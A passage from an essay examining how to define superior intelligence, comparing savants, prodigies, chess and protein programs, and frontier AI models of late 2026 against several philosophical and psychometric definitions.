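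The order therefore created a category of superintelligence without a comparison class or a required level of performance. It adopted the name before settling its meaning, giving Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities of the most advanced systems. As Arnold &amp; Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains, the order changes no statute, and only Congress can change the statutory definition.

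Other officials have kept the older meaning. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to go on writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a leading language model that has reached or is close to the "high bar of super intelligence". Federal usage is mixed. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in a Department of Energy announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names. In November Trump said that the financial regulator would soon make the new term mandatory. A company could then have to describe its spam filter to investors as superintelligent, even though the filter worked no better than before. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule could face a challenge on free-speech grounds.

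### When evaluators can't follow the work

Institutions can judge work they could not have produced. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding the factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can multiply can check the answer in minutes. Lean similarly lets mathematicians check proofs, which is why they could accept the Riemann proof as correct before any of them fully understood it.

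Much other work can't be checked this way. Lean can't determine whether a proof contains an important idea, and no program can verify a philosophical argument or a plan for the next 50 years of economic policy. Suppose the members of a prize committee can follow arguments only up to a certain difficulty. They can rank two essays below that level, but if both are well above it, they can't tell which is better and will probably prefer the clearer or more flattering one. An IQ test similarly can't rank two people who get perfect scores.

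Evaluators can sometimes wait for results. They can see whether patients recover without understanding how a drug works. But the results of an economic policy can take decades to appear, and a good result may be luck. Evaluators could also use another AI system to judge the work, but they would need a reason to trust it. They could test it on easier work that they can judge themselves, and would then have to assume that it stays reliable on harder work.

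It seems that a person or machine can be superior in a way that a competent community can't recognise. If two machines each design a bridge that no engineer can assess, and only one of the bridges would stand, the machine that designed that bridge did better, even if the engineers choose the other bridge. This counts against the view, which a relational theorist might hold, that superior intelligence is simply what a competent community recognises as superior.

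## How do the definitions classify savants, prodigies and present-day AI?

Savants, prodigies and AI models are good test cases for a definition of superior intelligence because they can all do some things far better than most people, and many of them do other things much worse. The evidence about them varies in quality because people tell stories about famous minds, and a colleague's story told decades later is much weaker evidence than a test result or a published theorem.

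### Four people

Kim Peek (1951–2009), an American who inspired the film *Rain Man*, was born without the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The psychiatrist Darold Treffert and his colleague Daniel Christensen wrote in *Scientific American* in 2005 that Peek knew more than 7,600 books by heart and could name the weekday for any date. His overall IQ was 87, lower than that of about 80% of people, but his scores on different parts of the test ranged from superior to intellectually disabled. He couldn't button his clothes, and he struggled with abstract ideas. When his father told him to lower his voice in a restaurant, for example, he slid down in his chair. The restaurant story is an anecdote, and the number of books is largely anecdotal too, since nobody tested him on all 7,600.

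Treffert spent decades collecting cases of what he called savant syndrome, a striking skill in someone with a disability. In *talented* savants the skill is striking in contrast to the person's disability, while in *prodigious* savants it would be remarkable in anyone. He knew of fewer than 100 living prodigious savants. Calling someone a savant therefore doesn't mean they are superior to a typical adult at anything.

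Many autistic people dislike the label "savant". Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that it replaced the offensive "idiot savant", that it isn't a recognised diagnosis, and that it encourages a stereotype, since most autistic people don't have savant skills and some people who do aren't autistic. They cite Joseph Straus, a music theorist, who would treat these skills as part of normal human variation. The title of his 2014 article ends with a plainer description, "Autistic People Who Are Good at Things".

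Solomon Shereshevsky was a Moscow newspaper reporter who never took notes. The psychologist Alexander Luria tested him on and off for about thirty years and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). In one test Shereshevsky studied a table of about 50 digits for three minutes and then recited it in 40 seconds. He could repeat some lists without warning more than 15 years later. But he had trouble recognising faces, and metaphors confused him because each word called up its own picture. Luria once gave him a table that began like this:

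1 2 3 4  
2 3 4 5  
3 4 5 6  
4 5 6 7

Shereshevsky memorised material that followed a pattern by using his usual elaborate images, and did not notice the pattern. Luria's tests are good evidence of what Shereshevsky could do, but the popular belief that he never forgot anything is legend. According to a 2017 article by Reed Johnson in *The New Yorker*, a relative remembered him practising for hours before his stage shows.

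The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) lost his college scholarship in southern India because he neglected every subject except mathematics. He had learned much of his mathematics from a book that listed about 5,000 results, mostly without full proofs. In 1913, while working as a clerk in Madras, he sent about 120 results of his own to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge. Many were new, and some were wrong. Hardy brought him to England, and the Royal Society elected him a fellow in 1918. His notebooks contain more than 3,000 results, and Bruce Berndt, who spent decades proving them, found very few serious mistakes.

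Ramanujan's worst mistakes concerned prime numbers. He believed he had a nearly exact formula for the number of primes below any given number. Hardy concluded that Ramanujan had in effect assumed that the zeta function has no complex zeros, which are the zeros that the Riemann hypothesis is about. In the most famous story about him, told by Hardy, Ramanujan instantly recognised 1729, the number of Hardy's taxi, as the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways. Ramanujan had apparently written down the same example years earlier, so he was probably remembering it.

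John von Neumann (1903–1957) is the usual example of a broad talent, and his publications support this. He proved the central theorem of game theory in 1928, gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical basis in 1932, and in 1945 described the design that most computers still follow. Other claims about him are anecdotal, such as the story that he divided eight-digit numbers in his head at age six. If true, this would make him a prodigy, a child who performs like a trained adult. The IQ scores quoted for him are guesses. The evidence for his weaknesses is also mostly anecdotal. His wife recalled that after 17 years in their house he didn't know where to find a drinking glass. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who knew both men, thought Einstein had the deeper and more original mind.

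### AlphaFold and Stockfish

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 contest, it predicted protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, about as accurate as an experiment. It had learned from roughly 170,000 known structures. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives, and it was poor at predicting how a single mutation changes a shape. No person can do the task unaided, so the human comparison is with a laboratory, which may need months or years for one protein.

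Stockfish, the chess program, allows a more exact comparison, because chess ratings give the size of a gap a definite meaning. The expected score of a player with rating A against a player with rating B, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, while Stockfish is rated around 3,600 on lists of chess programs. A gap of about 700 points means Stockfish should score roughly 98% against him. That figure is only an estimate, because the programs on those lists mostly play each other. Still, this is a rare case where the degree of superiority can be expressed as a number.

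Even chess programs have had blind spots. In 2017 the physicist Roger Penrose publicised a position in which Black has a huge advantage in pieces but can't get them out. Human players could see that White should draw, but leading programs of the time rated the position as winning for Black.

### The frontier models of late 2026

The best AI models are harder to assess than AlphaFold or Stockfish because they do so many things. People can also easily credit one model with the best results of several. An internal version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, older models from several companies out-argued debating champions, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Humanity's First Exam, but no single model is known to have done all three.

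In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI model, and rate it again. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics as a group, and each had done about eight hours of paid research. Many of them returned for coaching, in which they could argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

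Much of this advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached champions, though that is still impressive. The limit also cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. So the study supports a claim of superior persuasion by text, mostly of the kind that Bostrom calls speed superintelligence.

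The easy questions of Humanity's First Exam are weaker evidence for the other side than they seem. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models from early 2026 had got wrong. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that at least three of four human raters answered each of these starting questions correctly. Yet the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on the exam. Some raters were probably careless, but people don't excuse a model's mistakes for that reason.

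The models score lower when they have to be consistent. The exam groups its 544 questions into 136 families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers each variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. Astra passed 92.4% of families, and the top five models averaged 85.8%. With 97.8% accuracy per answer, Astra would pass only about 70% of families (0.978^16) if its mistakes were random, so they must cluster in particular families. A person with 90.8% accuracy and random mistakes would pass about 21%. People's mistakes probably cluster too, and the raters' figure covers only single attempts, so it is unclear whether people would do better than Astra on the stricter test.

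### Savant systems and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider calls AI systems with such uneven abilities *savant systems*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that a savant system surpasses people in at least one mental ability and falls below the level of a normal adult in others. Schneider contrasts it with "strict AGI", which behaves just like a normal person on ordinary mental tasks. Today's chatbots would have to get worse at some things to meet that standard. Schneider warns that people who expect humanlike AI to arrive before superintelligence could be caught off guard.

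Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, had already used "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, including a pocket calculator. He also considered a person working with a savant program, a pair that is at least as good as the person alone at everything and far better in the program's domains. Alpöge and Claude were arguably such a pair. Alpöge chose the approach, but according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he warned that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

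Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the term *strange intelligence*, meaning intelligence whose strengths, weaknesses or methods are very unlike ours. The opposite is *familiar intelligence*. Both are matters of degree, and both depend on who "we" are. Dogs are more familiar to people than octopuses are, and most students would find a calendar calculator's mind less familiar than a room-mate's. A mind can also seem familiar from its behaviour but work quite differently inside. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, tests only how familiar the machine's words are.

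This vocabulary improves on "savant" by not treating an unusual profile as a disorder. But we can't use it to judge who is superior, since an unusual mind can be brilliant or inept. Its main use is to warn against assuming that a machine's abilities come in the same combinations as a person's.

### Does a glaring error disprove great intelligence?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet a program that labeled the original correctly gives the altered version an absurd label. Critics took this as proof that such programs never learn what the pictures show.

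Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea in 2019. They altered pictures until a program misclassified them, labeled each picture with the program's wrong answer, and trained a new program on these pictures alone. Every label looked wrong to a person, but the new program classified unaltered pictures far better than chance. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about what pictures show, and the original program had been using it.

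Humans also have blind spots, and they too fail close variants of problems that they can solve. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence. A puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason is closer to Humanity's First Exam. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, and only about one adult in ten gets it. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version with the same logic, about checking whether people drinking beer are old enough, and nearly three quarters solved it.

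The inference holds if general intelligence means success at a wide range of goals, because one failure narrows that range very little. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that the same reasoning applies to successes, so an excellent IQ score doesn't establish general intelligence in a machine, and presumably the Riemann proof doesn't either.

A model that miscounts the mugs in one picture may just have slipped, but many similar mistakes can be evidence of a broader weakness. On Humanity's First Exam, 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A weakness across a whole domain is compatible with great general intelligence, but it counts against superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires superiority in virtually all domains. The weakness may not last, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and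 a Kaggle hackathon to test LLM* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

A critic could reply that reliability is itself part of intelligence. We wouldn't say that a pupil can do long division if she gets one sum in five right. Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence requires a system to *reliably* outperform the group of experts. Kelly and colleagues argue more practically that people can't hand important work to a model that sometimes fails at it. The five best models could solve every family of questions at least some of the time, but not consistently.

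How much consistency matters depends on whether anyone can catch the mistakes. Suppose that a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. If Lean checks every attempt, the chance of at least one correct proof in 500 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

Without a checker, the same model is wrong 99 times out of 100. Reliability also matters more in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. Reliability matters less when mistakes can be discarded, so the failed attempts Ramanujan erased from his slate don't count against him, but a surgeon can't erase a mistake.

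The critic is right about only some tasks. In discovery, where a correct answer is easy to recognise, success depends on the best attempt. When errors do lasting damage, a person who reliably does good work may be superior to a model that is usually brilliant.

Opponents can also exploit a weakness on purpose. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to search for flaws in KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. Their program won more than 97% of its games by capturing large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo didn't recognise were in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. KataGo was still far better than Pelrine at ordinary Go, and it was inferior only against the few opponents who knew its flaw.

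Doing well on easy questions doesn't guarantee reliability at work either. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Humanity's First Exam, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says it has very high intelligence and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement.

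### Seven cases under five definitions

The table applies five definitions to the seven cases. Each verdict is about whether the person or system is more intelligent overall than a typical adult, unless the cell specifies something narrower.

| | Test rank | Success across environments | Learning efficiency | Fit with surroundings | Social recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Peek | No: IQ of 87 | No: needed help with everyday tasks | Mixed: absorbed facts quickly, struggled with abstract ideas | Mixed: did well as a public speaker, with his father's care | For memory only |
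| Shereshevsky | Unknown: Luria's account gives no IQ | No: remarkable mainly for memory | Mixed: learned lists quickly, missed a simple pattern | Mixed: suited to the stage, hampered in reading | For memory only |
| Ramanujan | Unknown: no IQ score, and failed general exams | Unproven: excelled in one field | Yes in mathematics: went far with few books | Depends on the place: failed at college, thrived in Cambridge mathematics | Yes, but only after 1913 |
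| Von Neumann | Probably: no reliable score | Yes: major work in several fields | Probably: the evidence is largely anecdotal | Yes: influential in universities and government | Yes |
| AlphaFold | Not applicable: can't take the test | No: one kind of task | No: many examples, one skill | Yes, as a laboratory tool | Partly: a Nobel Prize went to its makers |
| Stockfish | Not applicable: can't take the test | No: one game | No: can't learn an unrelated task | Yes for analysis, though tournaments ban its help | Yes at chess |
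| Frontier models, late 2026 | Yes, but human norms may not apply | Probably for work through text; weaker with pictures | Mixed: need few moves in new games, after vast training | Depends on whether someone can check the work | Disputed |

Von Neumann is the only case with a favourable verdict under all five definitions, so his case does not help in choosing between them.

Defining superior intelligence as success across environments seems to give the wrong result for Ramanujan. Almost everyone would call him superior, but on the evidence we have, a definition that requires breadth can't rank him above a typical adult. Without that requirement, Stockfish would qualify too. It is better to say that Ramanujan was superior in mathematics and leave open whether he was superior in other areas, which still credits him with the ability people admire.

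The psychometric account and Chollet's classify Shereshevsky differently. The Wechsler test gives marks for repeating digits, so his memory would have raised his IQ. In Chollet's formula, memorising a random list scores zero however quickly someone does it, because there is nothing to work out. Chollet's verdict is right about the patterned table, where one short rule would have replaced all the images. It seems too harsh in general, since remembering everything after one reading is an advantage in learning.

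Peek's overall IQ score of 87 was slightly below average, but he was far above average at some things and far below at others. The score may correctly summarize his results while failing to describe his ability at almost any particular task.

AlphaFold qualifies under the definition based on fit with surroundings, but this seems wrong because a good thermostat also fits its surroundings. A relational theorist could answer that AlphaFold is part of the scientists' laboratory environment, so any gain in intelligence belongs to the scientists with their equipment. That answer is plausible for AlphaFold but less convincing for a model that finds steps its human partner can't yet follow.

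Frontier models do very well on human exams. In The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026), a reporter gave Claude Opus 5.5 the English reading questions and the mathematics questions from South Korea's latest university entrance exam. Claude answered all 74 correctly, in less than five minutes by its own estimate. A free version of Perplexity got 71 right and left two blank because it couldn't read a chart and a graph in the files. A student with 71 correct answers would almost certainly be able to read a chart, so we can infer less about the model from the same score.

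Opinions differ on whether to recognize the Riemann proof. The groups that checked it congratulated Alpöge on the achievement, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it, and that AI proofs have not yet given them that insight. On their definition, the same 17 million lines could become a proof later if mathematicians learned to follow them, even though the code and Claude's contribution would be unchanged.

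Mathematicians could still change how they rate Claude once they have studied the proof. When they analysed OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result, they found many familiar ideas that nobody had combined before. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that the full proof seems at first glance to use "completely different ingredients". If those ingredients turn out to be familiar, Claude's lead over human mathematicians will look more like a matter of speed and breadth of knowledge. It will be harder to believe that people only needed more time to find the proof if some of the ingredients are new.

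## Can one definition cover both humans and machines?

The five definitions disagree about Ramanujan, Shereshevsky and most of the machines, and a dictionary can't settle which is right. Rudolf Carnap, who described how concepts move from classifying to comparing to measuring, also proposed a way to choose between definitions. He thought that when a scientist replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one, we can ask whether the replacement is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is true.

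### Carnap's four tests

Chen uses four tests that Carnap set for such replacements. The first is *similarity*: the new concept should apply in most cases where people used the old one. Carnap allowed considerable differences, such as when zoologists replaced the old concept of fish, which included whales and seals, with a narrower one that leaves them out. The second test, *exactness*, requires rules of use clear enough to connect the concept with the rest of science, as physicists connected temperature with the motion of molecules.

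A concept is *fruitful* if it helps scientists formulate many general laws. This is hard to judge in advance. Carnap mentioned psychologists who defined a quantity by describing a test exactly, found no laws connecting the quantity to anything else, and dropped it. *Simplicity* matters least, and mainly helps in choosing between concepts that do about equally well on the other criteria. Defining intelligence as the speed of solving 1,000 equations would be simple and exact, but too far from what people mean by the word.

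### Does the word hide two concepts?

Carnap developed these tests while working on probability, which scholars had defined in many conflicting ways. He found that they were trying to define two different things. One is how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, such as that an old letter is a forgery. The other is how often something happens in the long run, such as a die landing on six. He concluded that no wider concept covers both, so anyone who discusses probability has to specify which they mean.

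"Intelligence" may similarly have two meanings, one about how individuals differ and one about what a single individual can do. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, report the psychologist Arthur Jensen's point that nobody could discover g by studying one person, because g is a pattern in the differences between people. Hermann Ebbinghaus, by contrast, discovered basic facts about memory in the nineteenth century with himself as the only subject. Like Ebbinghaus, an engineer who wants to know what a model can do needs only one subject.

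The same ambiguity affects "artificial general intelligence". Most people use the term for a system about as capable as a human. Gignac and Szodorai instead define it as the variation in scores that different tests share when many AI systems take them. They note that researchers have found general factors of this kind in dogs, deer and orangutans, so AGI in this sense could exist among very weak systems.

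The ambiguity between capacity and rank is less serious than the one Carnap found in "probability". He thought that neither kind of probability could replace the other, but a person's rank in a population follows from what that person and everyone else can do. A single definition could therefore treat capacity as the basic concept and derive rank from it.

Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* rejects the search for a single definition. It describes intelligence as a shortcut that humans evolved for noticing traits they value in one another, and compares it to beauty. That may be right about where the concept came from, but a concept that began in human perception could still lead to a more general one, as when physicists developed the sensation of warmth into temperature.

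### Chen's six verdicts

Chen applies the four tests to six existing definitions, looking for one that allows a fair comparison between people and machines:

| Intelligence as | In its favour | Main defect |
|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Exact, and very useful for people | A machine's score may not reflect what it can do elsewhere |
| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how AI researchers measure progress | "Complex" means different things for different agents |
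| Maximising reward | Simple, and useful in machine learning | Nobody can compare a person's inner rewards with a machine's |
| Adapting to an environment | Simple, and popular with experts | Too broad, since viruses adapt well |
| Learning efficiently | Draws attention to how a system learns | Children would be more intelligent than adults |
| Predicting accurately | Simple and easy to test | Weather-forecasting systems would be intelligent |

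Chen also imagines an ordinary person controlling a robot with superhuman strength and precision. The person can solve more problems with the robot than without it, but is no more intelligent. This is a good reason to give humans and machines the same physical equipment before comparing them.

The case against defining intelligence as learning efficiency is weaker. Chen takes the definition to assume unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet's formula lowers a learner's score for every bit of relevant experience it uses. Chen also objects that the definition would place people far below machines, contrary to the prevailing view. But a definition that has to agree with the prevailing view can never correct it.

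### Prediction plus benefit

Chen judges prediction the most promising of the six but thinks it leaves out action. Two people can predict rain equally well, but only the one who takes an umbrella benefits. Chen therefore proposes defining intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". To benefit, an agent must think of possible actions and judge how good their results would be. The benefit can go to someone else, such as the agent's family, if the agent values that.

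In one of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil for now, expecting the price to fall. The other reserves olive presses at a reasonable price and makes a fortune renting them out when everyone needs one. (Aristotle told much the same story about the philosopher Thales.) Chen counts the second person as more intelligent, which seems right. But suppose a third person makes the same forecast and also thinks of reserving presses, but can't afford the deposit. She gains nothing, though she reasoned as well as the second, so the definition works only if it compares people with the same resources.

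Chen concluded in January 2026 that AI agents in commercial use were not yet intelligent, because they mostly reacted to inputs, did not keep revising their own predictions, and had no benefit of their own to pursue. But GPT-6 Astra seems to pass the first half of the definition when it plays the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It works out the rules of each game as it plays, which lets it predict what its next moves will do, and it typically needs fewer moves than people do.

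It is harder to say whether Astra *benefits*. If reaching a winning position is enough, as it is for the human chess players in Chen's examples, then Astra benefits, and so does Stockfish. If the agent has to care about winning, the answer depends on whether a machine can care about anything, and there is no agreed way to test that. Chen wanted a definition that people could test, which the second reading does not provide.

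Chen suggests comparing people and machines in a simulated world. For example, a person and a laundry robot could each predict the weather and decide when to hang out the washing, and testers would record how accurate the predictions were and how wet the clothes got. The robot might predict rain correctly 90% of the time and keep 80% of the clothes dry, while the person might be right only 75% of the time but, by being cautious, keep 95% dry. Chen leaves open how to combine the two scores, so the earlier problem of choosing weights remains even with only two measures.

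### A definition for psychology and computer science

Gignac and Szodorai want psychologists and computer scientists to use matching definitions. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a new goal through perception and cognition, and artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to do so through computational algorithms. They would measure both with standardised tasks that are new to the test-taker and have answers that experts agree on.

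"Maximal" distinguishes what people can do from what they usually do. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between people's intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity. "New" distinguishes intelligence from expertise. On this definition, two students who practised recalling digits for about 250 hours in one experiment became experts without becoming more intelligent. They reached 68 and 82 digits, compared with about seven for a typical adult, and the student who reached 68 got to 106 after another 350 hours. In a different study, training people to recall digits did not even help them recall letters.

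In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had mostly shown achievement or expertise, since developers often trained them on the kinds of questions used in the tests. Some later results are hard to explain this way. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Claude can't have been repeating a proof from its training data, because nobody had published one.

Requiring novel problems still makes it hard to compare people with machines, because novelty depends on what each has seen before. A puzzle may be new to a child but familiar to a model trained on thousands like it. The same puzzle would then test intelligence in the child but perhaps only expertise in the model. Examiners could give each a different puzzle, but they would have to show that the two are equally hard.

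The difference between the two definitions also causes trouble. Chalmers discusses brain emulation, in which a computer would simulate a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. An emulation would achieve its goals through algorithms that copy human cognition, so it is unclear which definition would apply. It seems better to leave out how the agent works and define intelligence for both humans and machines as the maximal capacity to achieve new goals. This single definition is so close to Legg and Hutter's that it faces the same question of which goals to count.

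### Chalmers's way round the problem

Chalmers's argument about an intelligence explosion replaces intelligence with two capacities, G (such as programming) and H (such as some kind of reasoning), and depends on how they are related. G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level of H, there is a level of G above which every system has at least that much H.

Suppose that each time programming ability rises tenfold, from 1 to 10 to 100, reasoning ability rises by one point, from 1 to 2 to 3. Reasoning falls further behind, but a good enough programmer will still reach any level of reasoning, so programming loosely tracks it. If reasoning never rose above 4, programming would no longer loosely track it, and machines could keep getting better at programming without getting better at reasoning.

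Chalmers warns that capacities that go together in people may not go together in machines. He thinks this is less of a problem for his argument for two reasons. First, the link has to hold in only one type of system that people can build. Second, G may be linked to the ability to *create* systems with H, even if it isn't linked to H itself. For example, a superb designer could design happy systems without being happy. Neither point guarantees an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers's assumptions about growth lack support.

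The method is useful even for someone who doubts the explosion, because it separates a claim about one ability from the guess that other abilities come with it. For example, a model may be superior at proving theorems, but it is a guess that it would also be superior at running a hospital. That guess assumes the two abilities are correlated, and evidence about human mathematicians can't establish that correlation for machines.

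### Superiority with the blanks filled in

One can combine these ideas in a schema:

**A is superior to B for a class of tasks, in a range of environments, within a resource budget, by a stated norm.**

This definition is a reconstruction from the literature, not any one author's. The case for naming the tasks comes partly from *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025), which defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept after seeing some. Ng accepts that animals show intelligence by having offspring, since these are new examples of their species, but this is far from how people ordinarily use the word. Ng's point that intelligence is specific to a concept is still sound. Pigeons with a few weeks' training can sort breast-cancer slides with up to 95% accuracy, and this doesn't make them good at anything else that pathologists do.

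The environments come from Legg and Hutter and from relational accounts, the budget from work on the resources that learning and computing require, and the norm from Sternberg and others who study how societies choose what to value. The norm must specify how to combine results from different tasks and how large a lead must be to count as superior.

Here is the schema filled in for a human and for AI:

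| | Ramanujan over Hardy | AI models over elite debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Finding new formulas, such as ones for infinite series | Changing people's minds about a policy |
| Environments | Alone in Madras, or among mathematicians in Cambridge | Text conversations in an experiment |
| Budget | The books and time that each man had | Each side writes as fast and as much as it can |
| Norm | How many new formulas turn out to be correct | How far opinions move on a 100-point scale, measured straight afterwards |
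| A change that could remove the lead | Count only results with complete proofs | Limit the AI to human speed and length |

The claim about Ramanujan is plausible because Hardy, one of the best mathematicians in Britain, wrote that some of the formulas in Ramanujan's first letter defeated him completely. The claim is stronger because Ramanujan had fewer books than Hardy before coming to Cambridge. The claim about AI rests on the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Neither claim implies that the winner is more intelligent overall.

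### Is this a definition at all?

The schema can be a definition even though it has blanks to fill in, because exact concepts often have them. Speed is well defined, for example, but it has to be given relative to something. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 200 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 205 km/h relative to the ground, and physicists can't give the passenger's speed without choosing one or the other.

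The critic is right that the blanks alone don't make a claim about intelligence. If the task is lifting steel beams, a crane is superior to a builder under the schema, so the schema needs a rule about which tasks qualify. One option, borrowed from Chilson and Schwitzgebel, is to admit only tasks in which success depends on using information to achieve goals. With that rule, the schema defines superior intelligence in a given respect.

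By Carnap's tests, the definition is exact once someone specifies the task, budget and norm, but it isn't very simple. Its fruitfulness depends on those choices. IQ norms have proved fruitful for people because the scores predict many other things. Many other combinations would predict nothing of interest, and researchers would drop them, as they dropped the psychological tests Carnap mentioned.

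### What happens to being simply smarter?

Ordinary speakers don't seem to think of "smarter" as having blanks to fill in. A father who says that one of his daughters is simply smarter than the other expects the difference to show in whatever they try next.

Among people, this is a reasonable guess because mental abilities correlate. If scores on two tests follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the chance that the person who does better on one also does better on the other is

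1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. At 0.50 the chance is two in three, compared with one in two if the tests were unrelated. A total over many tests is a better guide than any single test. "Simply smarter" is therefore a rough forecast about tasks that nobody has listed, and the schema can express it by defining the class of tasks as "the mental work that these girls are likely to meet".

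The forecast is much less reliable for machines, since a model that solves very hard problems can miscount mugs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would avoid judging which kind of entity is smarter overall. This seems too strict when one agent leads under every reasonable weighting of the tasks. An ordinary adult is smarter than a toddler, even if the toddler knows something the adult doesn't. The schema does require giving up the idea that every human and machine has some amount of a single hidden quantity. The evidence for such a quantity is disputed even in humans.

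### Can people win by choosing the terms?

Stating the terms may make superiority too easy to claim, because a company can pick the tasks, budget and norm that suit its model. Sceptics, in turn, can stop counting a task once machines master it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess, once a proxy for thinking, suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

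People already do both of these things when they use the word "intelligent" on its own, and the schema at least makes them easier to catch. When the terms are explicit, a critic can change one and check whether the lead remains, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they slowed the AI down. Researchers can also publish their terms before running the test, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result.

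A narrow claim of superiority does little harm if it is presented as narrow. For example, a program can be better than everyone alive at reversing a million digits, but that ability need not impress anyone. The claim becomes misleading when a company establishes a lead on terms it chose, then leaves those terms out of its advertising. The schema can't prevent this. It also doesn't determine which tasks matter, so people will continue to argue about that.

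### Intelligence and moral standing

Even a fully specified claim of superiority doesn't settle how people should treat the superior agent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider two ways in which intelligence could matter morally. If it matters for its own sake, a machine that thinks very differently from people might still deserve moral concern. If it matters because it accompanies something else, such as sentience (the ability to feel) or membership in a moral community, they warn that machines may be intelligent without having that other property. This is the same as Chalmers's point about correlations, with sentience as the second capacity.

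Ng gives the example of a program that solves calculus problems better than most people but that few would call conscious. Ability is a poor guide to consciousness among humans too. A newborn baby would do worse than GPT-6 Astra on almost any test of reasoning, but nobody thinks the baby's pain matters less for that reason. A machine that surpassed every person at every mental task might or might not have feelings, and nobody could tell which from its test scores alone.
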